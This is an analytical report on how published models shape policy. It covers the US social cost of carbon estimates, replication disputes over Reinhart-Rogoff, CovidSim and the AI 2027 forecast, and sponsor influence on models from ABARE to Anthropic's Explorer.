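In 2006 the agency that sets American fuel economy standards assigned no monetary value to cutting carbon emissions, because estimates varied too much. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a tonne, the midpoint between zero and $14. Five months later it used $2 for harm to the United States and $33 for harm to the world. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the same review of published studies and arrived at $40 or $68 for the world.

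To end this confusion, the White House brought the agencies together in a working group in 2009. The group ran each of the three models on five scenarios, with 10,000 random draws of climate sensitivity per scenario, for a total of 150,000 runs at each discount rate. It averaged the results for each rate and used the average at the 3% rate as its central figure.

| Year | Central figure for a tonne emitted in 2020 | What changed |
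|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About $26 | First joint estimate |
| 2013 | About $43 | The models |
| 2017–2020 | $7 at 3%, as little as $1 at 7% | The inputs |
| 2021 | $51 | The inputs, back to those of 2016 |
| 2023 | $190 | Both |
| 2025 | None | Withdrawn |

The first two figures are in 2007 dollars and the later ones in 2016 to 2020 dollars, so part of the rise is inflation. Journalist Lisa Friedman's $42 for the Obama years, the $50 in GAO's comparison and the $51 from 2021 are essentially the same estimate.

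In 2013 the working group kept its inputs the same and switched to newer versions of the three models, which had new damage functions and, in two cases, an explicit treatment of sea-level rise. The switch alone raised its estimate of the social cost of carbon by about 65%.

The first Trump administration kept the same models and changed two inputs. GAO calculated that counting only damage within the United States cut the figure from $50 to $7 a tonne at the same 3% discount rate. The administration also added a 7% rate, which lowered the estimate to as little as $1, according to Senator Whitehouse's office (2020). Each change made the figure about seven times smaller. A rule that cost $300 million and prevented ten million tonnes of emissions would have a benefit of $500 million at $50 a tonne and $70 million at $7, so it would be worth having only if damage outside the United States were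 counted.

EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced nearly all of the earlier method. It used a separate model for each step, as the National Academies had advised in 2017, and averaged the results of three damage models, DSCIM, GIVE and Howard-Sterner. The resulting social cost of carbon was $190 per metric ton of CO2 with a discount rate that starts near 2%, $120 with a starting rate of 2.5% and $340 with a starting rate of 1.5%.

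A rough calculation can separate the causes of the rise from $51 to $190. DICE's figure is about 1.5 times as high at a discount rate of 2.5% as at 3%. If the old three-model average had changed by the same ratio, it would have been about $77 at 2.5%. The new report's figure at that rate is $120, so new models, data and allowances for risk raised the estimate by a bit more than half. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 2% raised it by more than half again. Lower discount rates therefore account for about two thirds of the whole increase on a logarithmic scale, and perhaps more, since the new rates also tend to fall over time.

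In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), a White House memorandum, then told agencies that "few to none" of their decisions would require a dollar value for emissions. Where appeals courts require agencies to count emissions, the memorandum tells them to count tonnes without assigning a dollar value, on the grounds that the uncertainties are too great.

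Omitting a dollar value for climate damage from a cost-benefit calculation has the same effect as entering zero. The Bureau of Land Management dropped the social cost of carbon from its analysis of a coal mine because one of its economists called the figure controversial. Metcalf and Stock report that a federal judge found the omission "arbitrary and capricious" in 2014. The 2025 memorandum states, however, that no Supreme Court ruling requires a dollar value.

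The policy was still in force in February 2026, when the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and counted no climate cost. The EPA estimated that Americans would gain up to $1 trillion, whereas Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates a loss of at least $700 billion from the repeal for cars and light trucks alone. The omitted climate cost explains only part of the gap, because the EPA also counted just the first two and a half years of a vehicle's fuel savings. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, has a stake in this dispute because it developed GIVE.

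### Opponents run the same models

Nordhaus posted DICE on his website, but the working group's calculations were harder to examine. The Institute for Energy Research, a think tank critical of climate regulation, complained that the group had not saved its intermediate results. Anyone who wanted to see the effect of a 7% discount rate had to rerun all the calculations.

Dayaratna and Kreutzer (2013), in *Loaded DICE*, reran the government's DICE model for the Heritage Foundation, using code from the EPA. Their first results were in line with the official ones. They then used the 7% discount rate that the White House had told agencies to include, left out damage after 2150 and took a lower estimate of climate sensitivity from a recent study. Together, these changes cut the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide from $37.79 to $4.03. The change in discount rate alone cut it to $5.87.

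Dayaratna and Kreutzer concluded that the model was open to political manipulation and could not justify costly regulation. They had shown that the result was fragile, but all three of their changes lowered it. Lower discount rates would have raised it just as easily, as in the EPA's $340 estimate. Stopping in 2150 avoids forecasting the distant future, but it sets all later damage to zero, which is a stronger assumption than it seems.

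The critics had a fair complaint about the 7% rate, because the guidance at the time called for it. The working group answered that 7% was not appropriate for effects on later generations, and that the guidance itself allowed for such cases. Resources for the Future added that the rate is inconsistent with the models' output, because the models measure damage as lost consumption, while 7% reflects the return on business investment. These are good reasons, but the group would have lost little by printing the 7% result beside them.

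Heritage's work on FUND led to the claim that carbon dioxide emissions could be a net benefit. *Empirically Constrained Climate Sensitivity and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Dayaratna, McKitrick and Kreutzer, 2017) argued that the official sensitivity values came from climate simulations without an empirical basis. According to National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023), a later study by the group also updated FUND's estimate of how carbon dioxide helps plants grow. The estimated cost of a tonne became very low, with a substantial chance of being negative until 2050.

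An invented example shows how the discount rate can change the sign of the social cost of carbon. Suppose emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide brings a benefit of $5 in 20 years and damage of $200 in 100 years. At a 3% discount rate, the benefit is worth $2.77 today and the damage $10.41, so the tonne has a net cost of $7.64. At 7%, the benefit is worth $1.29 and the damage 23 cents, so the tonne has a net benefit of $1.06. A negative social cost of carbon can therefore come from the choice of discount rate as well as from findings about crops.

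Heritage repeated the exercise on the EPA's newer models. Gae and Dayaratna (2025), in *Social Cost of Carbon*, report that DSCIM's estimates fall greatly, and could become negative, under assumptions they consider more reasonable. Heritage also took its reruns to officials. Its government relations director, Josh MacGregor, emailed the EPA to offer the agency's leadership a review which found that GIVE "fails sensitivity testing". The administration gave similar reasons for withdrawing the figure, though the memorandum doesn't cite Heritage.

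### Pindyck's illusion of knowledge

Pindyck, the best-known academic critic of these models, wanted stronger climate policy, or at least thought there might be a good case for it. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he wrote that the models tell us "very little". In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he called even "close to useless" a generous description.

Pindyck, an economist at MIT, grants that the early models taught people how emissions, warming and output are related, but he objects to governments taking numbers from them. He argues that modellers made up the damage function without theory or data, that nobody knows climate sensitivity, and that the models are no use for analysing the possibility of a catastrophe, which he considers the main reason to cut emissions sharply.

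He also rejects the usual remedy of giving each uncertain parameter a range and running the model thousands of times. If nobody knows the right formula, random draws from invented ranges can't supply it. The working group's 150,000 runs are less thorough than they look, because they varied climate sensitivity and the economic scenario but kept each model's basic damage formula.

According to Pindyck, even the choice of model hardly matters, because the discount rate largely determines the result. Nordhaus got $11 a tonne from a version of DICE, while the economist Nicholas Stern used PAGE and got policies consistent with more than $200, mainly because his discount rate was much lower.

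The official record partly supports him, since discounting explains most of the rise to $190. But replacing the models raised the figure by 65% in 2013, enough to change whether many regulations are judged worthwhile, and by roughly another half in 2023. Metcalf and Stock also found striking differences between the three models, with FUND's estimates well below the others.

Instead of using the models, Pindyck would ask experts how likely various catastrophes are. In his example, output 50 years from now has a 20% chance of falling by 10%, a 10% chance of falling by 30% and a 5% chance of falling by 50%. The expected loss is 2% + 3% + 2.5%, or 7.5% of output. He would then get a social cost of carbon by dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the tonnes of emissions cuts needed to avoid it.

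Anyone can follow this calculation, which is its great advantage. But its result still depends heavily on the discount rate, the problem Pindyck considers decisive. For a loss in a single year 50 years away, raising the rate from 3% to 7% makes the answer almost seven times smaller, about the same reduction as in DICE. He acknowledges this and suggests showing results for several rates. The experts' probabilities are also harder to check than a published formula. Epstein's argument that an unwritten model is still a model applies here, though Pindyck argues that the equations in the big models are opinions too, and that their complexity hides this.

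Metcalf and Stock reply from the point of view of a regulator, who has to use some number. Courts had ruled out zero, and agencies without a common method had used different values. They see the social cost of carbon as a process with published methods, outside review and regular updates. They expected evidence on damage from moderate warming to improve, and the three damage models of 2023 partly support this. They were less hopeful about catastrophes and discount rates.

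Resources for the Future's *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* points out that opponents of climate policy quoted Pindyck's title and first words but ignored his conclusion that ignorance is no reason to do nothing. Someone who accepts his criticism of the models can favour either a high carbon price as insurance or no price at all. The 2025 memorandum takes the second position, so it needs an argument for a price of zero as well as an argument against the models.

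### Choosing a target instead

Britain avoided part of this dispute. GAO reports that Britain and France value a tonne of emissions at the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to meet an emissions target. With this method, officials don't have to estimate climate damage in 2200, but someone still has to choose the target.

In 2010 the UK energy department published the 2050 Calculator, a model of the country's energy system. Users decide how far Britain should go on several dozen measures, such as wind power, home insulation and driving less, and see whether emissions in 2050 would fall 80% below their 1990 level, the legal target at the time. The department also published the spreadsheet behind the web page, so outsiders could inspect and change the calculations, and it took a simplified version to public discussions.

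The calculator makes people face trade-offs, because someone who rejects wind farms has to find the cuts elsewhere. A completed plan shows which options a person chose, but not whether they understood the energy system better. In the Hagen trial of the simulator En-ROADS, users gained confidence without judging real proposals differently. The calculator also can't help anyone decide whether the target is worth its cost, which is the question the social cost of carbon is meant to help answer.

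On a similar page for AI, visitors could try to keep office workers' pay from falling by using taxes, transfers and retraining. Anthropic could add this to the Explorer without first settling how fast AI will improve.

### Did openness narrow the dispute?

In the American argument, Dayaratna and Kreutzer, Pindyck, and Metcalf and Stock all pointed to the discount rate, climate sensitivity and the damage function, and the 2025 memorandum lists versions of the same assumptions. *Meta-emulation* (2025), whose code and data are on GitHub, examines how assumptions about time preference and the damage from warming contribute to the spread in published estimates of the social cost of carbon.

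Open code was only part of the reason people learned which assumptions drive the social cost of carbon. In 2009 a National Research Council committee had already surveyed published studies, found values from $1 to $100 a tonne, and traced the range to the discount rate and the damage estimates. The later reruns showed how much each assumption mattered in the government's own version, which helped people argue about a particular rule.

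The estimates did not get closer even though people agreed on where the dispute lay. By 2025 they ranged from the EPA's $340 to Heritage's results near or below zero, a wider range than the committee's even after adjusting for inflation. Both predictions in the earlier table about whether a shared model helps opponents therefore came true.

There was some progress on factual questions. After public comments on its estimates in 2013, the working group asked the National Academies for a review, and that review shaped the EPA's new method. The improvements included new emissions projections, which even the hostile National Review article called far more realistic than the old ones. The article also complains that the working group's reports never cited Heritage's three peer-reviewed studies. If that is right, the group missed an easy chance to explain in public why it disagreed.

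Publication also let others keep using the estimates after the first Trump administration withdrew them. GAO found in 2020 that several states were using values largely based on the withdrawn federal figures, and Canada had adopted the working group's earlier method.

Experience with climate models suggests that openness will narrow some disputes about AI more than others. Surveys and workplace studies can measure how often people use AI and how much it saves them, so disagreement about the Explorer's main inputs could shrink within a few years. How much a gain to shareholders should count against a loss to office workers is more like the discount rate, and so is the question of whose losses to count. The Explorer covers only the United States, so a legislator who used it to judge a tax on computing power would be leaving out effects abroad, perhaps without noticing, which is the same choice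 that took the social cost of carbon from $50 to $7.

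## Three disputes over published models

When Heritage analysts reran the government's climate model, their first results matched the official ones, so the argument that followed was about assumptions. Outsiders found mistakes in three other influential calculations: a 2010 paper on government debt and growth, the epidemic model CovidSim, and the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read story about the arrival of superhuman AI. None of the three is an economic model of AI, but people used numbers from each to argue about policy or about how to prepare for the future.

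Critics complained about coding errors, assumptions that a reasonable person could reject, and results stated too confidently. Commentators often confused these complaints. A builder can fix a coding error in an afternoon, but that does not settle a dispute over an assumption.

### An average of −0.1%

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff sorted annual records from 20 rich countries between 1946 and 2009 by government debt as a share of GDP. On average, economies grew by about 3–4% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP and shrank by 0.1% a year when it was higher. Median growth also fell above that level, but only to 1.6%.

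The paper reports averages and has no equations for how an economy works, yet politicians treated it much as they treat a model's results. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan called it "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% of GDP harms growth (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*). George Osborne, the British chancellor, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's senior economic official, also cited it.

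Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their data for each country but had not said which years they used or how they averaged them. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried repeatedly to reproduce the averages and failed. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), his teacher Robert Pollin at first assumed Herndon was wrong. Herndon asked for the workings three times. Reinhart sent the spreadsheet on 4 April 2013 and told him to publish whatever he found, as Pollin (2014) reports in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*. Eleven days later, more than three years after Reinhart and Rogoff's paper first appeared, Herndon, Pollin and their colleague Michael Ash posted a critique.

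They calculated that average growth with debt above 90% of GDP had been 2.2%. Three things explain most of the difference:

- A spreadsheet formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- The calculation left out four or five years just after the Second World War in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, whose economies were mostly growing. It kept the same period for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four years.
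- Every country counted equally, however long it had spent above 90%. New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as 19 British years with average growth of 2.4%. Without New Zealand, the published average would have been 1.2%.

The table uses results from Herndon and colleagues to show the effect of changing only one of these. Every row except the first also corrects a copying mistake that changes the result by 0.1 points.

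| Change | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (as published) | −0.1% |
| Correct the formula | 0.3% |
| Restore the missing years | 1.4% |
| Give every year equal weight | 1.7% |
| All three | 2.2% |

The formula error was the clearest of the three mistakes and had the least effect. The weighting is a matter of judgement. Herndon and colleagues concede that nineteen years in one country are not nineteen independent pieces of evidence, but counting countries equally lets one bad year in New Zealand drive the result. Their stronger criticism is that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained their choice of weighting, and that the result did not hold under other reasonable choices.

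In their first reply, which appears in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Reinhart and Rogoff respond to criticism*, Reinhart and Rogoff called the formula error "a significant lapse on our part" but rejected the charge of selective omission. Their *Errata* (2013), published on 5 May, gave corrected figures and a new spreadsheet. With two missing New Zealand years restored, average growth above 90% is 1.0% using their original data on that country's growth and 2.0% using another historical series, which dates a boom and bust there a year later. The drop in median growth above 90% is a full point with the first series and 0.4 points with the second. Their main claim, that median growth was about one point lower, therefore depends on New Zealand's early postwar statistics.

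Even an undisputed average would not show that debt slows growth, because slow growth also raises debt by reducing tax revenue. In *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data*, Kimball and Wang (2013) found no evidence in the same data that high debt slows growth.

Much of the public criticism focused on the spreadsheet error, the least important fault. Common Dreams' *Did Spreadsheet Error Cost You Your Job* (2013) suggested that people worldwide should be asking that question. The World Economic Forum's guide attributed the −0.1% to the spreadsheet error alone. A writer at Econlib also overstated the error's effect, then published a correction after two readers objected. The critique contained the figures needed to avoid this overstatement.

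Herndon and colleagues say their work changed the debate over cutting public spending, but they do not name any budget that changed. Reinhart had testified on debt before the House Budget Committee in March 2011, two years before outsiders could check the average.

### CovidSim and the lockdown

CovidSim simulates individual people who meet at home, at school and at work and infect one another. On 16 March 2020 its builders at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, which estimated that 510,000 people in Britain would die if nothing was done, the figure Saltelli and colleagues criticised. According to a University of Cambridge article on the model, people often cite the report as a main reason for the lockdown that soon followed. The team did not release the model's code at first.

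The code was public by 6 May, when Jones (2020) asked members of a mailing list on system safety to find people qualified to review it. In the message, *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, Jones adds that earlier versions had attracted few reviewers. Even during a pandemic, publishing code evidently does not guarantee that anyone qualified will read it.

One online critic complained that the Imperial team's program could give different answers to the same question depending on how a computer ran it, with a difference of 80,000 deaths in one comparison. The team replied that it knew of these small differences and considered them acceptable in a model that relies on chance. This reply is weak because a simulation that uses random numbers should still give the same result whenever it starts from the same seed, the number that fixes the random sequence. The critic had found a real bug, but a bug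 of this kind is little evidence about whether a lockdown would prevent deaths.

Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge mathematician, independently ran a cleaned-up version of the code and got numbers mostly within 5% of those in *Report 9*, with the same trends. Eglen did not review the epidemiology. A separate team later matched the published results exactly with the original, unreleased code, but only on one cloud computing service and not on a Linux machine.

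A successful rerun shows that the program produces the published number, but the number may still be wrong. Herndon's team found the errors by reproducing the −0.1%.

Researchers at Edinburgh University went further and compared the model with what happened. They found that it forecast the epidemic well, but only if each infected person initially passed the virus to about 3.5 others, while *Report 9* had used values of up to 2.6. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* reported their work as a confirmation. The researchers also drew attention to a little-reported forecast that closing schools would raise the total number of deaths in the long run.

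The most thorough examination came from a team in Amsterdam, London and Poznań in February 2021. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers narrowed CovidSim's 940 parameters to the 19 that seemed to matter most, then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two sets of lockdown rules. Three parameters accounted for about half of the spread in predicted deaths under one set and two thirds under the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how far social distancing cut contact between people, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated.

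The model also magnified uncertainty. The 19 inputs varied by about 20% around their averages, but the predicted deaths varied by 39% under one set of rules and 61% under the other. *Report 9* had projected 8,700 deaths under the stricter rules. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few gave five or six times as many. Actual deaths exceeded most of these projections.

The most serious weakness was the use of a single figure with no range. The bug got attention because it was easy to ridicule. The game programmer John Carmack, who had helped with the code, welcomed the code's release. In boomzilla's forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*, one reader found a critical article damning, then read Carmack's tweets in full and saw how selectively the article had quoted them.

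None of this could have influenced the first lockdown, because the government acted weeks before outsiders saw the code. Most of the later findings pointed to more deaths than *Report 9* had projected, so a minister who had known of them in March would have had at least as much reason to act quickly. But the forecast about schools might have affected which measures the government chose.

### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

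*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about an AI that becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group published a forecasting model and its roughly 300 lines of code at the same time. The model estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does the job of a human AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

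The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published a long examination of the code on 19 June. One of the model's two methods extends a trend in AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can usually complete. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for an endless series of doublings is then finite:

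4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, AI will within four years be able to do tasks of any length, regardless of the length of tasks it can do today. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, though its median date was 2035.

Because the curve's doubling times shorten, large disagreements about the threshold also have less effect on the forecast date. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while a colleague thought six weeks was enough. Those thresholds differ about 80-fold, but the curve reaches them only about eight months apart. If every doubling took 4.5 months, they would be 28 months apart.

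The 10% was a fixed number with no range, and titotal found the arguments for it weak. Another curve with the same number of parameters fitted the eleven historical data points just as well but gave a horizon of a few months in 2030 instead of an infinite one.

Some of the other problems titotal found were closer to mistakes. The model assumes that AI speeds up its own development. When titotal ran that part backwards, the result implied that progress in 2025 was more than 60% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at 3–30%. The group's preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", came with a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.

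Members of the group shared a graph as the prediction of *AI 2027*, but it was a rough sketch and did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the code used 10%.

Openness alone had not exposed these problems quickly. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another outsider describes running the code earlier and setting the probability of the superexponential curve to about zero because it looked suspicious. That was the right parameter to change, but the outsider did not notice how strange the curve was and missed several of the other faults. Finding those required someone to work through the equations.

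Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. Afterwards, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thanked titotal with a $500 reward, agreed that the graph did not represent the model and withdrew one of their arguments. They still defended the superexponential curve as plausible and said forecasters have to estimate important factors even without data. They first wrote that the critique would not move their median date much, then edited the reply to say it might.

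In the critique, titotal mistakenly called part of the documentation a falsehood because it seemed to omit a parameter, then found the parameter in a table and apologised. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but objects to the word "bad" in its title, and argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

Lifland conceded that readers could have mistaken the forecast for a simple extension of measured trends. He was reluctant to add a prominent warning because he feared that ordinary readers would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. Builders of public economic models face the same temptation to avoid prominent warnings, because a warning strong enough to be honest may drive readers away.

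The group had already released a revised model, with median dates of 2029 and 2030, before the critique appeared. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced it and put the full automation of coding three to five years later. The group said this was mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point, a part of the earlier model that titotal had criticised. The published reasons do not show how much of the change came from the critique, and a later date does not prove that the first was wrong. titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the data, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never, and endorsed none of them.

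The forecasters changed their own dates, a clearer result than either of the other two disputes produced. The decisions at stake were mostly private, since titotal had seen people base life decisions on the forecast.

### Which faults openness exposed

| | Debt and growth | CovidSim | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| When outsiders got the workings | After three years, one team only | Within about seven weeks | At publication |
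| Coding errors | A formula dropped five countries | Results varied with how the computer ran the code | The assumed speed-up contradicted a forecaster's own estimate |
| Disputed assumptions | Weights and missing years | Values of a few parameters | Shape of the curve |
| Overconfident presentation | Politicians called the result conclusive | One number without a range | A graph that the model did not produce |
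| Decision that changed | None that the critics name | None; the lockdown came first | The forecasters' own dates |

Access to spreadsheets and code mattered most for finding coding errors. Readers could not have discovered from the 2010 paper alone that a formula stopped five rows too early, and only the code showed that the *AI 2027* forecast did not use its fitted curve. In each dispute, the model's builders corrected at least some of what outsiders had found, as supporters of open models would predict. But these disputes are famous partly because outsiders found something, so they are a poor guide to how often published code contains serious mistakes or how often anyone checks it.

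Openness showed how much the disputed assumptions mattered but did less to settle them. The reruns showed that New Zealand's postwar statistics moved an average by a full point, and that three of CovidSim's 940 parameters caused most of the spread in its results. People still had to decide which values to believe, though the actual death toll helped in CovidSim's case. More than a year after the critique of *AI 2027*, the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) still included a segment on when time horizons go infinite.

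People could have caught some of the overconfidence without any code. In August 2010, Reinhart and Rogoff had warned that growth does not suddenly go from normal to poor as debt rises from 89% to 91% of GDP, just as driving does not suddenly go from safe to deadly between 54 and 56 miles an hour. Their note gave readers reason to doubt the word "conclusive".

Among the public models of AI's economic effects, these disputes make publishing the code more urgent for GATE than for the Explorer, which outsiders can check more easily from its paper. A mistake in GATE's search for the best investment plan could go unnoticed for years, as the missing rows did. The builders of both models could also make misleading attacks harder by publishing, next to the code, how much each main assumption changes the results. A critic who found a bug that changed a result by a tenth of a point would then have to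 explain why it mattered more than an assumption that changed it by ten points.

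## Who pays for models and sets their defaults

A model with no coding errors can mislead people if someone with a stake in the answer decided what it calculates. A sponsor can choose the question, the structure of the equations, the defaults and the data, and can decide whether and how to publish the results. Capture means that a party with a stake controls one or more of these choices. Having a stake does not by itself count as capture, because almost everyone who pays for a model has one.

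Most of the documented cases come from climate policy, where old files have become public and some of the people involved have talked.

### Paid seats on a government committee

In 1993 the Australian Bureau of Agricultural and Resource Economics (ABARE), a government research agency, began building MEGABARE, a model of what it would cost to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The government had told ABARE to raise 30%, and later 40%, of its budget from outside, so the agency offered sponsors places on the model's steering committee.

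The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Report of the investigation into ABARE's External Funding* (1998) lists who paid for ABARE's MEGABARE model and its successor, GIGABARE. MEGABARE cost nearly A$650,000, of which the Australian Coal Association and the Business Council of Australia gave A$160,000, about a quarter, and government departments gave A$127,000. For GIGABARE, ABARE charged A$50,000 a year for a seat. Nine of the ten members in 1996–97 came from industry, including Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and the mining company BHP, and they paid 45% of that year's budget. By the Ombudsman's figures, industry as a whole provided less than half of the money, although the Australia Institute, a think tank that opposed the modelling, wrote at the time that fossil-fuel industries had provided most of it.

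In May 1997 the Australian Conservation Foundation, an environmental group, asked to join without paying. ABARE's director replied that the group's expertise would be valuable but refused to waive the fee. The foundation complained to the Ombudsman, who concluded that ABARE had set up the committees mainly to raise money, that the fee shut out poorer groups, and that the public could reasonably think the research favoured industry. She did not examine the model or question the integrity of ABARE's modelling.

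ABARE had also left the industry sponsors out of its main report on MEGABARE's results. It argued that the sponsors had paid for building the model, not for the policy research that used it. The Ombudsman rejected this distinction because the assumptions built into a model affect every result it produces.

Alan Powell, an economist whom ABARE had appointed as an independent adviser, resigned in July 1997. He complained that ABARE was slow to document GIGABARE and seemed to treat it as private property. A month later he wrote that sponsors had probably not had unreasonable influence on the published results. His statement is useful evidence because he was a critic of ABARE, although ABARE also tried to hire him to write the missing documentation.

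Files released later contain stronger evidence. Drilled's *ABARE 2026* (2026), an investigation by a climate news outlet, draws on nearly 2,000 pages from the National Archives of Australia. In 1990 Shell suggested that ABARE study how greenhouse policies would affect Australia's coal and gas exports. ABARE went on to study the cost of cutting emissions, and Drilled found no sign in the files that it had estimated the cost of failing to cut them. Brian Fisher, who ran the agency, told the outlet that he had wanted a model that included climate damage, but neither the government nor industry would pay for more than a prototype. If he is right, the sponsors shaped ABARE's research by funding work on the cost of cutting emissions but not a full model of climate damage.

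Other files show sponsors controlling what ABARE published. In 1992 the Meat Research Corporation commissioned a study of emissions from livestock, and its programme manager wrote that the corporation was "not in the business of undertaking research to 'shoot industry in the foot'". The contract gave the corporation ownership of the report and kept it confidential. In April 1994, around the time the government began discussing a carbon tax, ABARE published a reworked version that did not mention the corporation. The press release said cutting farm emissions could cost farmers A$652 million. An oil industry association commissioned a study of its own economic benefits, read the drafts and asked ABARE to move the dollar figures nearer the front.

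These documents show sponsors controlling what ABARE wrote, but they concern other projects. No one has produced a similar letter about MEGABARE's equations or defaults. The known problems with MEGABARE are the question it was used to answer, the access that sponsors bought and the failure to name those sponsors.

The way an agency presents a result can matter as much as the result. The Australia Institute pointed out that, according to the modelling the government relied on, the average Australian's income would double by about January 2025 without emissions cuts, and two months later with them. The delay amounts to a loss of less than half a percent of income, which seems much smaller than the same loss given as a total in millions of dollars.

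### Consultants who counted only the costs

From 1991 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, paid the consulting firm Charles River Associates to estimate what climate policies would cost (Franta, 2021, *Weaponizing economics*). The studies left out the benefits of avoiding climate change. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, told Franta he thought the API knew the models "would produce the results the API wanted", namely a cost.

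The cost followed from the economists' assumption that the economy was already using its resources in the best possible way, which meant any limit on emissions had to reduce output. Many economists without oil funding would have made the same assumption. Bernstein says a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did similar work, although oil companies funded that group too.

The defaults made the estimated cost large. In a 1997 study of the proposed Kyoto climate treaty, the firm assumed that clean energy would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much if technology did better than expected. In an invented example, a country spends $100 billion a year on fossil fuels and replaces a fifth of them with clean energy. At six times the price, the switch adds $100 billion a year to its energy bill. At four times the price, the "optimistic" case, it adds $60 billion.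 At 1.5 times the price, it would add $10 billion. A legislator who saw both of the firm's results might think it had tested the assumption thoroughly, but both prices were very high.

The firm kept the details of its models private, so critics could not replace the six with a lower number and rerun the calculation. Its reports named the API as the sponsor, but the people who quoted them often did not. In a 1992 letter to the New York Times, an API executive described the firm as an economics research organisation and did not mention that the API had paid for the study. In 2009 Representative Virginia Foxx called the firm "independent" in Congress, and in 2013 Senator James Inhofe said that, to his knowledge, nobody had challenged it, although critics had done so by 1997.

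Franta concludes that this work played a key role in defeating American climate policy for decades. Opponents of climate bills quoted the estimates constantly, but it is unclear from the record how many votes the estimates changed, and senators from states that produce coal or oil had other reasons to vote no. Franta discloses having worked as a consulting expert in climate lawsuits, to which these findings may be relevant.

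Bernstein still believes the cost estimates were sound, and he may be sincere. The API could hire economists whose usual methods already gave the answer it wanted, so it did not have to ask anyone to change a number. This kind of capture is hard to detect by examining one model, because the sponsor's influence lies in which modellers it pays and which questions go unfunded.

### The interests behind the AI models

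Anthropic earns money when people and firms use its AI, so it has a stake in the Explorer's results. It says the model will inform the research it funds and the policy ideas it proposes. It had proposed some of those ideas before the Explorer came out. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (June 2026) sorts possible American policies by how badly AI affects jobs, and separates steps worth taking now from responses to keep ready.

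Complaints about Anthropic's role also predate the Explorer. When the company launched an economics programme in 2025, the blog post *Anthropic launches program to track fallout from AI* asked, "Can anyone say 'conflict of interest?'" Anthropic's head of policy programmes had said that such work should not have "predetermined outcomes", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Program Probes 'Good and Bad' of AI Disruption*. Neither statement is evidence about a particular model, so it is more useful to examine Anthropic's choices.

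Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* mocked the Explorer for leaving out human extinction. The day before the Explorer's release, an Anthropic safety researcher had publicly said the chance of extinction within a decade was more than 10%. Anthropic says on the page that the model omits catastrophic risks, so it isn't hiding the omission, but visitors still see only futures in which the worst outcome is high unemployment. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown 2026) notes that the model also omits political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development. Legislators therefore can't use the Explorer to see what a pause would do, and a pause is one of the policies that would cost Anthropic most.

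Anthropic's interests are more complicated than the API's. Investors and customers would probably like a model in which AI is powerful, and legislators may regulate less if the harm to workers looks manageable. The table shows how each of six modelling choices changes the results compared with the obvious alternative.

| Choice in the Explorer | GDP gain | Workers' pay and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The supply of capital responds strongly to higher returns | Higher | Better |
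| Job losses do not reduce spending | Higher | Better |
| People who change occupation earn full pay at once | Little effect | Better |
| AI does no physical work | Lower | Better |
| The productivity gain starts at a quarter of what Claude data suggest | Lower | Worse |
| AI speeds up research only slightly | Lower | Worse |

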